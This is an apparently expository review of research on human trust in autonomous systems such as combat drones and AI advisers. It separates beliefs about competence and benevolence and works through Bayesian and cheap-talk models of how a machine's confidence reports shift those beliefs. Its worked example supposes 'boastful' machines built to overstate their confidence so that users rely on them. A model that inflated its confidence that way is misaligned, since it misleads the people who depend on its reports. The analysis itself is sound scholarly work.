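# Human trust in autonomous systems: beliefs about competence and benevolence, and how a machine's self-reports change them

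## What it means to trust a machine

Researchers in psychology, robotics and engineering study trust in autonomous systems, which concerns how people come to depend on machines that make some of their own decisions, such as autopilots, driverless cars, warehouse robots and language models that give advice. Anyone who depends on such a machine forms at least two beliefs about it, one about whether it can do the job and one about whether it acts in their interest. Many of these machines now produce statements about themselves, such as how likely an answer is to be right, and researchers want to know how those statements affect each belief.

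A pilot sets the autopilot's heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, and thinks no more about it. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) imagine the same pilot on a dangerous mission where an autonomous drone replaces the trusted human wingman, who flies alongside for protection. They expect the pilot to recoil, even though the pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases. They argue that the autopilot performs a fixed function that the pilot can easily check, whereas with the drone the pilot has to give up control in the belief that it will "have his back". A pilot who is sure that the drone flies well may still doubt that it will come to help.

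That pilot is imaginary, but the drones exist. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to an uncrewed jet, whose own software worked out how to carry them out. The US Air Force calls such drones collaborative combat aircraft. At the start of December it had not yet fielded any operationally. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a general's worry about the mental load the drones will add.

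Some pilots welcome the drones. In Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), the former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall recalls asking a crew developing tactics for the drones why he saw so little resistance. A young fighter pilot answered that the drones were going to save their lives. Kendall thinks trust has to build over time, above all in simulators. Hours in a simulator would show a pilot both how well the drone flies and whether it turns back for someone in trouble. If a hesitant pilot comes to trust the drone this way, the pilot may have changed their belief about its competence, its benevolence, or both. The growth of trust with experience is therefore not a reason to doubt that these are two separate beliefs.

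The competence belief is the belief that a machine can do the task. Other authors call this ability, capability or performance trust. The benevolence belief is the belief that the machine acts in the person's interest. A closely related idea is shared intent, which means that the machine pursues the same goals as its human partner, with the same priorities. The priorities matter because a drone could pursue the same mission as its pilot but rank the target above the pilot's safety, which would give the pilot good reason to worry.

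### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the later work starts from a definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which was written about colleagues and managers rather than machines. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. Trust therefore requires having something to lose, but not every risk involves trust. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to parties who seem to act by their own will, so it is unclear whether it covers an autopilot.

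*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the concept of trust to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The paper uses a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this model, so it depends on what people believe about the machine and influences what they intend to do with it.

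Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition of trust seems closer to Lee and See's than Lee and See suggest. Lee and See classify it as an intention, but Mayer and colleagues also call the willingness to be vulnerable an attitude, and they insist that it carries no risk until someone acts on it. The two accounts are easy to combine. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on beliefs about that party, and it is an attitude whatever the person then does.

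Trustworthiness is how much a machine deserves people's trust, and people can misjudge it.

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act or following its advice. Many authors call the latter compliance. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it, such as workload, the operator's confidence in their own skill, and the effort of switching the machine on. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but don't rely on it because they don't have time to engage it.

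The opposite case, relying without trusting, is also common. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. From the outside, this looks like trust. People also go along with someone when they have no alternative. In interviews from *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted the competence of AI systems, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still used the systems heavily, because a chatbot is always available and nobody has to be embarrassed in front of it. The interviews give no reason to think that the students also doubted the systems' goodwill.

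Current research on AI advice mostly distinguishes trust from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a person's broad impression of a system and reliance as something that varies from case to case, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites work in which people accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. An experimenter who records only whether people took the advice has therefore measured reliance, but not their beliefs about the system's competence or benevolence.

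### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes a person seem trustworthy, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity.

Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. It doesn't automatically carry over to other domains. A company may trust an analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the trusting person, apart from any selfish profit motive. It implies some attachment to that person. Integrity is the perception that the trusted party keeps to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. Signs of it include fairness, a good report from others, and a match between words and deeds. Someone who faithfully puts profit above everything else has no integrity in this sense unless the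 person judging them approves of that principle.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate the difference between ability, benevolence and integrity with a junior employee choosing a mentor. One candidate knows the profession and the company's politics and has a spotless reputation, but has no particular attachment to the employee. The employee might not confess a mistake to this person, who might use the information in whatever way helped the company most. A second candidate is devoted to the employee but doesn't know who in the organisation should hear what, and could do real damage to the employee's career. A manager might also be very kind to one favourite while treating everyone else badly, and the favourite would have to wonder how long the kindness would last. The three qualities can therefore vary separately, although Mayer and colleagues note that this doesn't make them unrelated.

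Mayer and colleagues also consider a person's propensity to trust, which they treat as a stable trait. Some people trust readily and others hardly at all, before they know anything about the other party. This propensity matters most at the beginning, when people have little else to go on.

Lee and See adapted the list for machines as performance, process and purpose. Performance is how well, reliably and predictably the automation has worked so far. Process is how it works, meaning whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why someone built it. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) gives the example of a robot moving boxes in a warehouse. A worker trusts its performance if they think it has the control and dexterity to avoid hitting people, its process if they think its programming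 includes good collision detection, and its purpose if they think its designers meant it to operate without hurting anyone.

The standard mapping pairs ability with performance, integrity with process, and benevolence with purpose. The first and last pairs match fairly well, but integrity and process match rather badly. Both papers also sort qualities from earlier studies into their own categories, and they sometimes put the same quality in categories that don't correspond.

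| Quality in earlier studies | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Ability | Performance |
| Loyalty | Benevolence | Purpose |
| Consistency | Integrity | Process |
| Reliability | Integrity | Performance |
| Shared values | Integrity | Purpose |
| Openness | Integrity or benevolence, depending on whether the openness is general or towards the trusting person | Process |

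Reliability is hard to classify in studies of machines. People start to wonder about the character of a colleague who keeps failing to deliver, but they conclude that a pump controller that keeps failing is a bad controller. Lee and See count reliability as performance, which is natural for automation, but it means that a questionnaire item about reliability can count towards integrity in one study and competence in another.

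Process is an odd stand-in for integrity. An operator could understand a machine's algorithm perfectly and judge it right for the job without learning whether the machine's messages are truthful. Lucas and colleagues also describe integrity mainly as consistency and assign principles such as "do no harm" to benevolence. Mayer and colleagues had explicitly warned that consistency isn't enough, since a person can be consistently selfish. It is safer to keep a separate term, the integrity belief, for the belief that the machine keeps to acceptable principles, including honesty. This is related to the benevolence belief but distinct from it, because an honest machine may still serve someone other than the operator.

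Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which people are using the automation within the designers' intent, and say that it corresponds to benevolence. But the two coincide only where the designers meant well by the user. A gambler playing a slot machine is using it exactly as its makers intended, but that doesn't mean the machine serves the gambler's interest. Lee and See's examples are things like autopilots and process controls, where it is usually fair to assume that the designers meant well.

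So the labels are a poor guide to what a researcher has measured. The questions "Do you understand how the system works?" and "Is the system honest with you?" could both appear under process or integrity, even though a person could easily answer yes to one and no to the other.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways in which reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and its usual cause is an alarm that keeps going off for nothing. (They had a third term, abuse, for managers and designers who automate a job without thinking about the people left to work with the result. Abuse can then produce the other two.)

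Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot's ability and didn't take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in after the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

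The remedy in all these cases is calibrated trust, or trust that matches how trustworthy the machine is for the task at hand. Too much trust is called overtrust and tends to lead to misuse, while too little is called distrust and tends to lead to disuse. Lee and See add that trust can be right on average and still be too imprecise to be useful. It has poor resolution if a large difference in the machine's capability changes it only slightly. It lacks specificity if it attaches to the whole system when only one part deserves it, or if it reflects the machine's long-run record and ignores its current performance. A pilot with well-calibrated trust might leave the autopilot to hold altitude in calm air but watch it closely in some other mode.

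On this view, more trust isn't always better. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that researchers broadly agree that the goal is appropriate reliance. It also warns that lowering people's trust may lead them to avoid a system altogether without improving their decisions about it.

In the standard account, Lee and See compare trust with the machine's capability, and their diagram of calibration uses "trustworthiness" to mean capability. By that standard, a person could be perfectly calibrated and badly mistaken about whose interests the machine serves. Lucas and colleagues extend calibration to the other grounds for trust. They warn that workers tend to assume that a new machine was built with good intentions, even when its developers had selfish ends, and may fail to notice, for example, that upgraded equipment collects sensitive data about them. These workers' beliefs about the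 equipment's benevolence are wrong, even though their beliefs about its competence may be accurate.

Calibration has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Calibrated confidence is a property of the machine's own statements. A machine has it if its stated chances of success match its actual success rate, so that out of 100 tasks on which it gives itself an 80% chance, it succeeds at about 80. As a formula:

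P(success | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every value *p* that the machine states.

Calibrated trust is a property of the person, separate from the calibration of the machine's confidence figures. An operator may ignore perfectly calibrated figures, and an operator who has watched an overconfident machine for long enough may learn exactly how far to discount its figures. Calibrated figures can also be useless for deciding a particular case. A machine that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% before every task is calibrated, but its reports don't help the operator choose which tasks to take over.

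### Automation and autonomy

The word "machine" has so far covered both the autopilot and the drone, but Lyons and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation does a narrow, well-defined job within limits that a designer or operator sets beforehand. It may have some flexibility within those limits, but it has no authority to decide where and when they apply. An autonomous machine can make decisions independently of human control, adapt to situations its designers didn't foresee, and to some extent direct its own actions. The boundary isn't sharp, and Lyons and colleagues concede that all these machines run on algorithms and that the distinction depends partly on the observer.

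In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, an article for War on the Rocks, the test pilot Search (2026) describes the first live flight of the software that runs collaborative combat aircraft. The software had a task that sounds simple. It had to hold an altitude and an airspeed, and choose which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. At one point the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded a heading that the team had planned in advance. When an ordinary autopilot does something surprising, it is a fault, and the pilot knows how to respond. The new software may find good solutions that nobody anticipated, so an operator has to deal with behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". Search complains that no existing manual teaches operators to tell whether a surprising agent is smart or broken.

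Search presents this as a problem about competence, and it is one, but it also helps explain why beliefs about benevolence matter more when a machine has discretion. If a machine can respond to a situation in only one way, an operator who knows that it works knows nearly everything about how it will respond. If it can choose among several responses, its competence determines only which ones it could carry out. Which one it chooses depends on what it is trying to achieve and what it will give up to achieve it. A drone that can shield the pilot or press on towards the target might do either, and the pilot may be too busy to supervise the choice.

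Discretion alone isn't enough, however. Lyons and colleagues mention an automated warehouse cart that chooses its own goals and routes and steers around the staff. It has plenty of autonomy, but nobody needs to feel that it is on their side. The robots in a manufacturing cell constantly exchange parts with a human worker, so they depend on each other, but the work is regular enough that the worker needn't attribute any human quality to the robots. The autonomous wingman combines great autonomy with great interdependence. Lyons and colleagues hypothesize that people working with it have to attribute benevolence to it, or they will spend the mission checking on it and second-guessing it. This is plausible, since constant checking would cancel much of the advantage of having the drone.

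A human-autonomy team is a group in which people work interdependently towards a common goal with at least one machine that has some authority over its own actions.

A pilot can doubt a drone's benevolence without doubting its competence. If the drone would abandon its pilot because its engineers gave it the wrong priorities by mistake, a sceptic could say the pilot's worry is only about the quality of the engineering. But somebody may have chosen those priorities, such as a commander who would rather lose a pilot than the target. That drone works as intended, and the pilot still has reason to hesitate. Lee and See would trace the hesitation to the people behind the machine, because automation has no intentions of its own and only embodies those of its designers. People can hold beliefs about a machine's benevolence without having settled whether a machine could have any.

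### What machines report about themselves

People can learn about a machine by watching it, by reading about it, or from the machine itself. A self-report is anything the machine communicates about itself, such as its confidence, its limits, its aims, or why it failed. Most of the research is on three kinds of self-report.

A confidence report gives the machine's estimate, in words or numbers, of how likely it is to be right or to succeed. A drone's report might read, "I have an 80% chance of jamming that radar." On its face, this is only about competence. Anyone with enough records can check how accurate such reports are, so their calibration can be measured.

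Stated intent describes whose interests the machine serves, as in "I will break off the attack if you are in danger, because your safety comes first." Sometimes a manual or manufacturer provides this description instead. One of Lyons and colleagues' sample messages, "I plan to complete the tasks in area 3", forecasts the machine's next action but doesn't tell a partner whose interests it serves. Another version does describe the machine's priorities, by adding that it chose those tasks because they matter to the partner. Such a claim is much harder to check than a percentage, because a drone may fly many missions before one forces a choice between the pilot and the target.

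The last kind of self-report is the account a machine gives after a failure, such as a drone saying, "I turned the wrong way because I misjudged where the patrol area ended." This account admits a lack of skill, but the drone could instead blame a faulty sensor, apologise, promise to do better, or explain that it left the area on purpose to protect another aircraft. The pilot has seen the same wrong turn in every case, and the wording can affect whether they attribute it to the drone's ability or its priorities.

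## What theory predicts a self-report will do to each belief

Suppose a drone reports that it is 90% sure it can jam a radar. The figure may be high because the drone is good at jamming radars, or because its maker wanted pilots to rely on it and programmed it to sound sure. The pilot can't tell which is true, so the report is evidence about both the drone's skill and its honesty about its chances. If the drone then fails, the pilot has to decide how much the failure counts against each.

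### Judging knowledge and intent together

Children face a similar problem when they learn words from other people, who may be ignorant or may be trying to fool them. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a mathematical model of how children decide whom to believe. In one experiment the paper covers, four-year-olds watched a puppet look under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and then point to one of them. At first, the children always chose the cup it pointed to. After hearing that the puppet always told lies, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. The puppet knew where the sweet was in both cases, so a child who considered only its knowledge would have followed it both times.

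In the model, an informant is either knowledgeable (*k* = 1) or ignorant (*k* = 0), and is trying either to help (*h* = 1) or to hinder (*h* = −1). When the informant uses the label *ℓ* for an object whose correct label is *s*, the child applies Bayes' rule:

P(*s*, *k*, *h* | *ℓ*) ∝ P(*ℓ* | *s*, *k*, *h*) × P(*s*) × P(*k*) × P(*h*)

The left side is the plausibility of each combination of correct label, knowledge and intent after the child hears the informant. To find it, the child multiplies the combination's prior plausibility by how likely such an informant would be to use the label the child heard. A knowledgeable informant has the correct label in mind, while an ignorant one has a random label. A helpful informant usually says the label they have in mind, and an unhelpful one usually says a different one. So if a child knows that an object is a ball and hears someone call it a shoe,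 the child should think the speaker is less likely to be knowledgeable and less likely to be helpful.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the choices of four-year-olds across four experiments, and Shafto and colleagues argue that neither knowledge nor intent alone could explain the results. Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet even after the warning. The model can reproduce this if younger children start with a stronger assumption that people are helpful, although Shafto and colleagues concede that the three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar". Eaves and Shafto (2017), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, describe a debate over whether children's choices reflect inferences about intent at all.

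"Helpful" here means only that the informant tries to get the listener to believe what the informant believes. This is candour, and it doesn't require the informant to care what happens to the listener.

### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a machine that reports its confidence. Suppose a machine is either capable (right 90% of the time) or weak (right 60% of the time). It is also either candid, reporting its true success rate, or boastful, always reporting "90% sure" because its maker built it to win reliance. The operator initially believes that half of these machines are capable and 80% are candid, and treats the two qualities as independent.

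| Type of machine | Starting probability | After "90% sure" | After "90% sure" and a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable and candid | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Weak and candid | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Capable and boastful | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Weak and boastful | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

When the machine says "90% sure", the operator can rule out the weak and candid type, which would have said "60% sure". The other three types would all have said "90% sure", and their starting probabilities add up to 0.6. Dividing by that total gives the new beliefs:

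P(capable | "90% sure") = (0.4 + 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.83

P(candid | "90% sure") = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67

The belief that the machine is capable has risen from 0.50 to 0.83, and the belief that it is candid has fallen from 0.80 to 0.67. The second belief falls before anything has gone wrong because every boastful machine makes this claim, while only half of the candid ones do.

The machine then fails. Capable machines fail 10% of the time and weak ones 40%, so the operator multiplies each of the three remaining probabilities by the failure rate for that type. This gives 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the capable and candid type, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the capable and boastful type, and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the weak and boastful type. The total is 0.09.

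P(capable | "90% sure", failure) = (0.04 + 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.56

P(candid | "90% sure", failure) = 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44

If the machine had failed without reporting a confidence level, belief in its capability would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.20, and belief in its candour would have stayed at 0.80. The confident report therefore protects the machine's reputation for capability but damages its reputation for candour.

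If the machine succeeds after saying it is "90% sure", the belief in its capability rises to 0.88 and the belief in its candour rises to 0.71. Further successes can raise the belief in capability towards 1, but they can never raise the belief in candour above its starting value of 0.80. A capable boastful machine behaves exactly like a capable candid one, so people can't tell them apart by their successes.

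If the machine says "60% sure" instead, the operator knows that it is weak and candid, so P(capable) goes to 0 and P(candid) goes to 1. A later failure changes neither probability, since the operator already expected the machine to fail 40% of the time.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The beliefs of exactly 0 and 1 are the least realistic results, because they depend on candid machines never making a mistake about themselves and boastful ones never admitting doubt. A cleverer maker might have a boastful machine sound unsure now and then to seem honest. If boastful machines said "60% sure" one time in five, hearing it would raise the belief in candour to 0.91 instead of 1, and leave a 5% chance that the machine was capable. The example also gives each machine a single figure for all its work. A very capable real machine might still report 60% on a hard task, and that report would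 be much weaker evidence about its general ability.

The predicted falls in the belief that the machine is candid are more robust. A claim to be "90% sure" will lower this belief whenever boastful machines make the claim more often than candid ones. A failure will lower it again whenever, among machines that make the claim, boastful ones fail more often than candid ones.

How far the beliefs fall depends heavily on where they start. An operator who begins 98% sure that machines of this kind are candid, and still thinks half of them are capable, will be 91% sure that this machine is candid after it reports being 90% sure and then fails. This operator resembles the three-year-olds in the model, who assumed so strongly that people are helpful that contrary evidence had little effect.

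The example also leaves out a machine that is sincere but a poor judge of itself. *Do I know that you know what you know?* (Buchsbaum, Bridgers and colleagues, 2012) includes this possibility in a model of how adults treat other people's statements. The model has one variable for what an informant knows and another for self-knowledge, or how well the informant's stated certainty matches that knowledge.

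In their experiments, a woman called Ann recommended one of two blocks for setting off a musical machine. She told some participants that she knew which block was better and others that she was guessing. A demonstration then contradicted her. In the second experiment, which had 74 participants, the block she recommended failed all six times and the other block always worked. Ann then recommended one of two new blocks and told everyone that she knew which was better. Participants rated how likely each block was to work on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who had first heard her admit to guessing rated her new choice 7.0, about the same as her first. Those who had first heard her claim to know rated her first choice 8.61 and her new one 5.88. The gap between the groups' final ratings was only marginally significant, but the drop in the second group was clear, and the model fitted people's choices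 better when it included self-knowledge. The ratings reflect how much people relied on Ann's word about the blocks, and the experiment didn't ask what they thought of her motives.

Buchsbaum and colleagues argue that participants thought Ann was unreliable rather than lying, because they still rated the block she recommended above the other one. This rules out a liar like the puppet, who always points the wrong way, but not someone who claims knowledge whether or not she has it, since her recommendations may still be better than chance.

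An operator who can imagine a machine being honestly mistaken about itself will blame a failed prediction mostly on its competence, including its ability to judge itself, while one who suspects deliberate exaggeration will blame its honesty more. Suppose that half of the weak candid machines in the worked example sincerely overrate themselves and say "90% sure". A failure then lowers the belief in honesty only to 0.71, instead of 0.44, and lowers the belief in capability further than in the original example, to 0.29.

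### Costless messages and conflicting interests

The boastful machine follows a fixed rule, but economists have asked what a speaker would choose to say if the listener knew the speaker's interests and allowed for them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself doesn't change either side's payoff, and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone.

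In a standard numerical case of their model, adapted here to the drone, the drone's chance of success on a mission is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and its software can calculate the value. The pilot wants to rely on the drone exactly as much as its chance of success warrants. The maker, who controls what the drone reports, always wants 0.1 more reliance than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the pilot's actual reliance and the level that side wants.

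Exact figures can't work here. If the pilot believed them, the maker would have the drone add 0.1 to each one. A pilot who realised this would subtract 0.1, the maker would then add more, and the pilot could no longer learn anything from the figures. A cruder report can work, with the drone saying "low" if its chance is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The pilot then assumes the average chance for each message, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the chance is exactly 0.3, the maker wants reliance of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference. It prefers "low" below 0.3 and "high" above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie.

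If the maker wanted only 0.02 more reliance than the pilot did, the drone could credibly use up to five grades of confidence. If it wanted at least 0.25 more, no report could carry any information. This matches the general result of Sobel and Crawford, in which the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected incorrect statements in one of the original proofs, but the theorem still holds.) Even similar interests don't guarantee good communication, because there is always another equilibrium in which the pilot ignores every report and the maker therefore has no reason to make the reports informative.

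The theory therefore predicts that a person's belief about benevolence will limit how much a confidence report can change their belief about competence. A pilot who thinks the drone's maker shares their aims can learn a lot about the drone's skill from the confidence figures it reports, but one who thinks the maker mainly wants the drone to be used should treat "84%" and "91%" as nearly the same.

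Real confidence reports differ from costless messages because someone can often compare them with what happened. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which information is verifiable, so that speakers can withhold it but can't lie. A log of a drone's forecasts and results falls somewhere between the two, because a thousand forecasts of 90% are easy to check even though any one of them is nearly impossible to refute.

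A good record is still limited evidence of motive. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), people whose motives are uncertain become credible by being accurate and useful over time, and can then benefit from exploiting that reputation. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) considers an expert whose ability and integrity are both in doubt. If she cares enough about seeming skilled and unbiased, she may tell the truth whether or not she is biased, so the decision maker learns about her ability but not her bias. Similarly, a maker who expects buyers to check a machine's early forecasts has a good reason to make them accurate, whatever it plans to do later, so accurate forecasts in a trial are better evidence of competence than of benevolence.

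### From candour to benevolence

Strictly speaking, candour is a sign of integrity rather than benevolence. A parking camera may report its chance of error honestly and still serve the council's interests, not the driver's.

A person can treat candour as evidence of benevolence only if they believe that machines that serve their users are more likely to be candid than machines that don't. Suppose the operator in the worked example thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine serves their interests, and that 95% of machines that serve their users are candid, against 65% of those that don't. The overall chance of candour is then still 80%. Suppose too that benevolence is independent of capability and affects the reports only through candour. Hearing "60% sure" then raises the belief in benevolence from 0.50 to 0.59. Hearing "90% sure" and seeing a failure lowers it from 0.50 to 0.33. If both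 kinds of machine were equally likely to be candid, the belief in benevolence would stay at 0.50 whatever the operator learned about the machine's candour.

This premise is reasonable in many cases but not all. Suppose an app that diagnoses car faults says it is only 60% sure what is wrong, so the owner should book a paid inspection. If the garage that does the inspection owns the app, admitting doubt can bring it business. Admitting doubt is evidence against one selfish motive, the wish to have users rely on the machine's answer, but not against a selfish motive that the doubt serves. A benevolent machine might also be less than candid, overstating its confidence for the user's good, for example to get a hesitating user out of a burning building.

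### What research on human advisers predicts

Experiments on people who give advice or testimony suggest that confident speakers are more credible at first. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), errors damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about the mistaken testimony. In a case described in The Psychologist, a confident witness to a car accident was more credible than an unconfident one until both turned out to have been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The unconfident witness was then more credible. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, but children aged five and six did not.

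Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that the way a person expresses confidence also matters. In one experiment, 444 people chose a partner for a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs, with a chance to win $50. Some read written statements from two candidates, one claiming to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the other expecting to be below average. Others watched videos in which the candidates gave only background information. The confident man stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward and spoke softly.

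At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average in the practice round, 60% of the readers chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one. Tenney and colleagues explain this difference by plausible deniability, since the confident man in the video had never made a claim that his score could prove false. The questions were about wanting to work with the candidates and trusting them to do a good job, so they concern competence and reliance, not goodwill.

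If people treat machines the same way, stating confidence as a percentage is risky because the figure is easy to check. A machine that sounds sure through a steady voice or fluent writing might keep the benefit of its confidence after it has been wrong.

The readers' switch to the cautious candidate doesn't quite follow from the worked example. In that example, a machine that says "90% sure" and fails once still has a 56% chance of being capable, so its expected success rate is about 77%, compared with 60% for a machine that said "60% sure". An operator who cared only about the next result should still choose the machine that said "90% sure". But Tenney and colleagues' participants knew more than this operator, because a score on a whole practice round is much stronger evidence of ability than one failure. Once the two candidates looked equally poor, the false claim could decide the choice.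 The worked example therefore predicts a switch only when people have enough evidence to stop using confidence as a guide to skill, or when they value honesty for its own sake.

The opposite strategy is to admit uncertainty, which public agencies have often hoped would earn people's trust. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, quote a 1988 manual that warned agencies that hiding uncertainty was likely to undermine trust. They found almost no research testing this claim, and thought admitting uncertainty could just as plausibly raise doubts about an agency's honesty or competence. So they wrote imitation news stories in which the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated a cancer risk, and varied whether the agency admitted that the true risk might be lower.

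Their first study, with 272 readers, found no significant effect of the admission. It was a weak test, because 58.5% of the readers given a single figure thought they had been given a range. Readers did rate the agency as more honest when it put the risk at one in a thousand rather than one in a million. People may find bad news more believable when it comes from an official body they expect to be reassuring, which would fit the idea that an unwelcome admission is better evidence of honesty than a welcome claim.

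*Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1995) concluded, after further studies and two focus groups, that an agency's discussion of uncertainty may signal both honesty and incompetence to some people. Neither belief concerns whether the agency is on people's side. The paper says this finding needs confirmation, and people's general attitudes to risk seemed to affect their reactions to the problems in the stories more than the uncertainty did. Still, the pattern matches the worked example, where "60% sure" raises the belief in candour and lowers the belief in competence. A study with a single question about trust could therefore find no effect even though the report had moved two beliefs in opposite directions.

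### Whose benevolence is it?

One objection to applying these predictions to benevolence is that, as Lee and See argue, a machine has no intentions except its designers'. If so, a pilot who says the drone is on their side is really saying that its designers meant it to protect pilots. Lee and See call the machine's lack of its own intentions a fundamental challenge for research on trust in automation, because loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people.

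The worked example still holds under this objection. It doesn't require anyone to think that the machine wants anything, because the maker decided what the machine would say. A pilot who notices that the machine overstates its abilities has learned something about the maker. If Lee and See are right, a machine's statement of its aims, such as "Your safety comes first", would also be a message from its maker.

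Lee and See also mention experiments by Muir and Moray that fit this view, in which operators who read a description of what the automation was for trusted its purpose highly from the start. Between people, by contrast, faith in someone's motives usually comes last, after they have been seen to be reliable for a while. But Lee and See accept that people may attribute motives to machines, and expect this to happen more as machines become more sophisticated and start to speak.

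Lyons and colleagues reply that machines with discretion are different, because people who can't see what determines a machine's actions may have to attribute goals to it in order to work with it at all. In one study they cite, people complied twice as often with software's requests to re-route a drone when they could see the reasons for them, and trust no longer correlated with compliance. One reading is that people rely on trust when they can't see a machine's reasons.

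Their other argument concerns machines that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They can pick up habits that seem alien to the people working with them. In a cooperative video game, some spaceships learned to spin as they flew, possibly because the game registered collisions only at the centre of the ship. A player who knew exactly what the designers wanted would still not have expected the spinning.

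This is a good argument that the designers' intentions are an incomplete guide to what a learning machine will do. It doesn't show that the machine has intentions. Lyons and colleagues claim only that people may begin to genuinely attribute intentions to autonomous machines, a prediction about people that Lee and See already partly accept. Experiments can settle whether a person's belief about benevolence is about the machine or its maker.

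An experiment could test whether beliefs about benevolence are about the maker or the machine. Two groups of pilots would fly with the same drone, but one would be told that its maker is paid for every hour the drone flies, and the other that the maker is paid only when pilots come home safely. Two more groups would hear the same description of the maker but fly with drones that behave differently when the pilot is in danger. If beliefs about benevolence are about the maker, they should change with the description, and a betrayal by one drone should damage trust in all the maker's other products. If they are about the machine, pilots should be able to trust one drone and distrust another from the same factory. Lyons and colleagues' argument also implies that, for the same maker, beliefs about the individual machine should matter more as it gains discretion.

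The clearest test of whether beliefs about benevolence concern the machine or only its maker would be a drone that abandons its pilot because of something it learned in training, when the pilot has good evidence that the maker never wanted this. If the beliefs concern only the maker, the pilot should still believe the maker means well and conclude that the drone was poorly engineered. If the pilot instead says that the engineers meant well but the drone can't be trusted to look after anyone, the belief is about the drone. Researchers would have to ask about the machine and its maker separately, and also about the organisation that deploys the machine, since studies of people at work suggest that the organisation matters too. Respondents could take a questionnaire item such as "the system has my interests at heart" to refer to any of the three.

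## Questionnaire studies: do people hold the two beliefs apart?

A pilot who rates a drone six out of seven for both skill and looking after its pilot may hold two separate beliefs about it, or may just like the drone. Researchers can't tell which from one pair of ratings, so they look at how answers vary across many people and machines.

### How researchers build a trust questionnaire

To build a questionnaire, researchers first collect possible questions or adjectives, called items, from dictionaries, theories and older questionnaires. They discard the unclear or irrelevant ones and give the rest to a sample of people. Then they test how many different things the items measure, whether people answer related items consistently, and whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. *Human and AI Trust* (2025) follows these six stages to build a questionnaire about medical AI.

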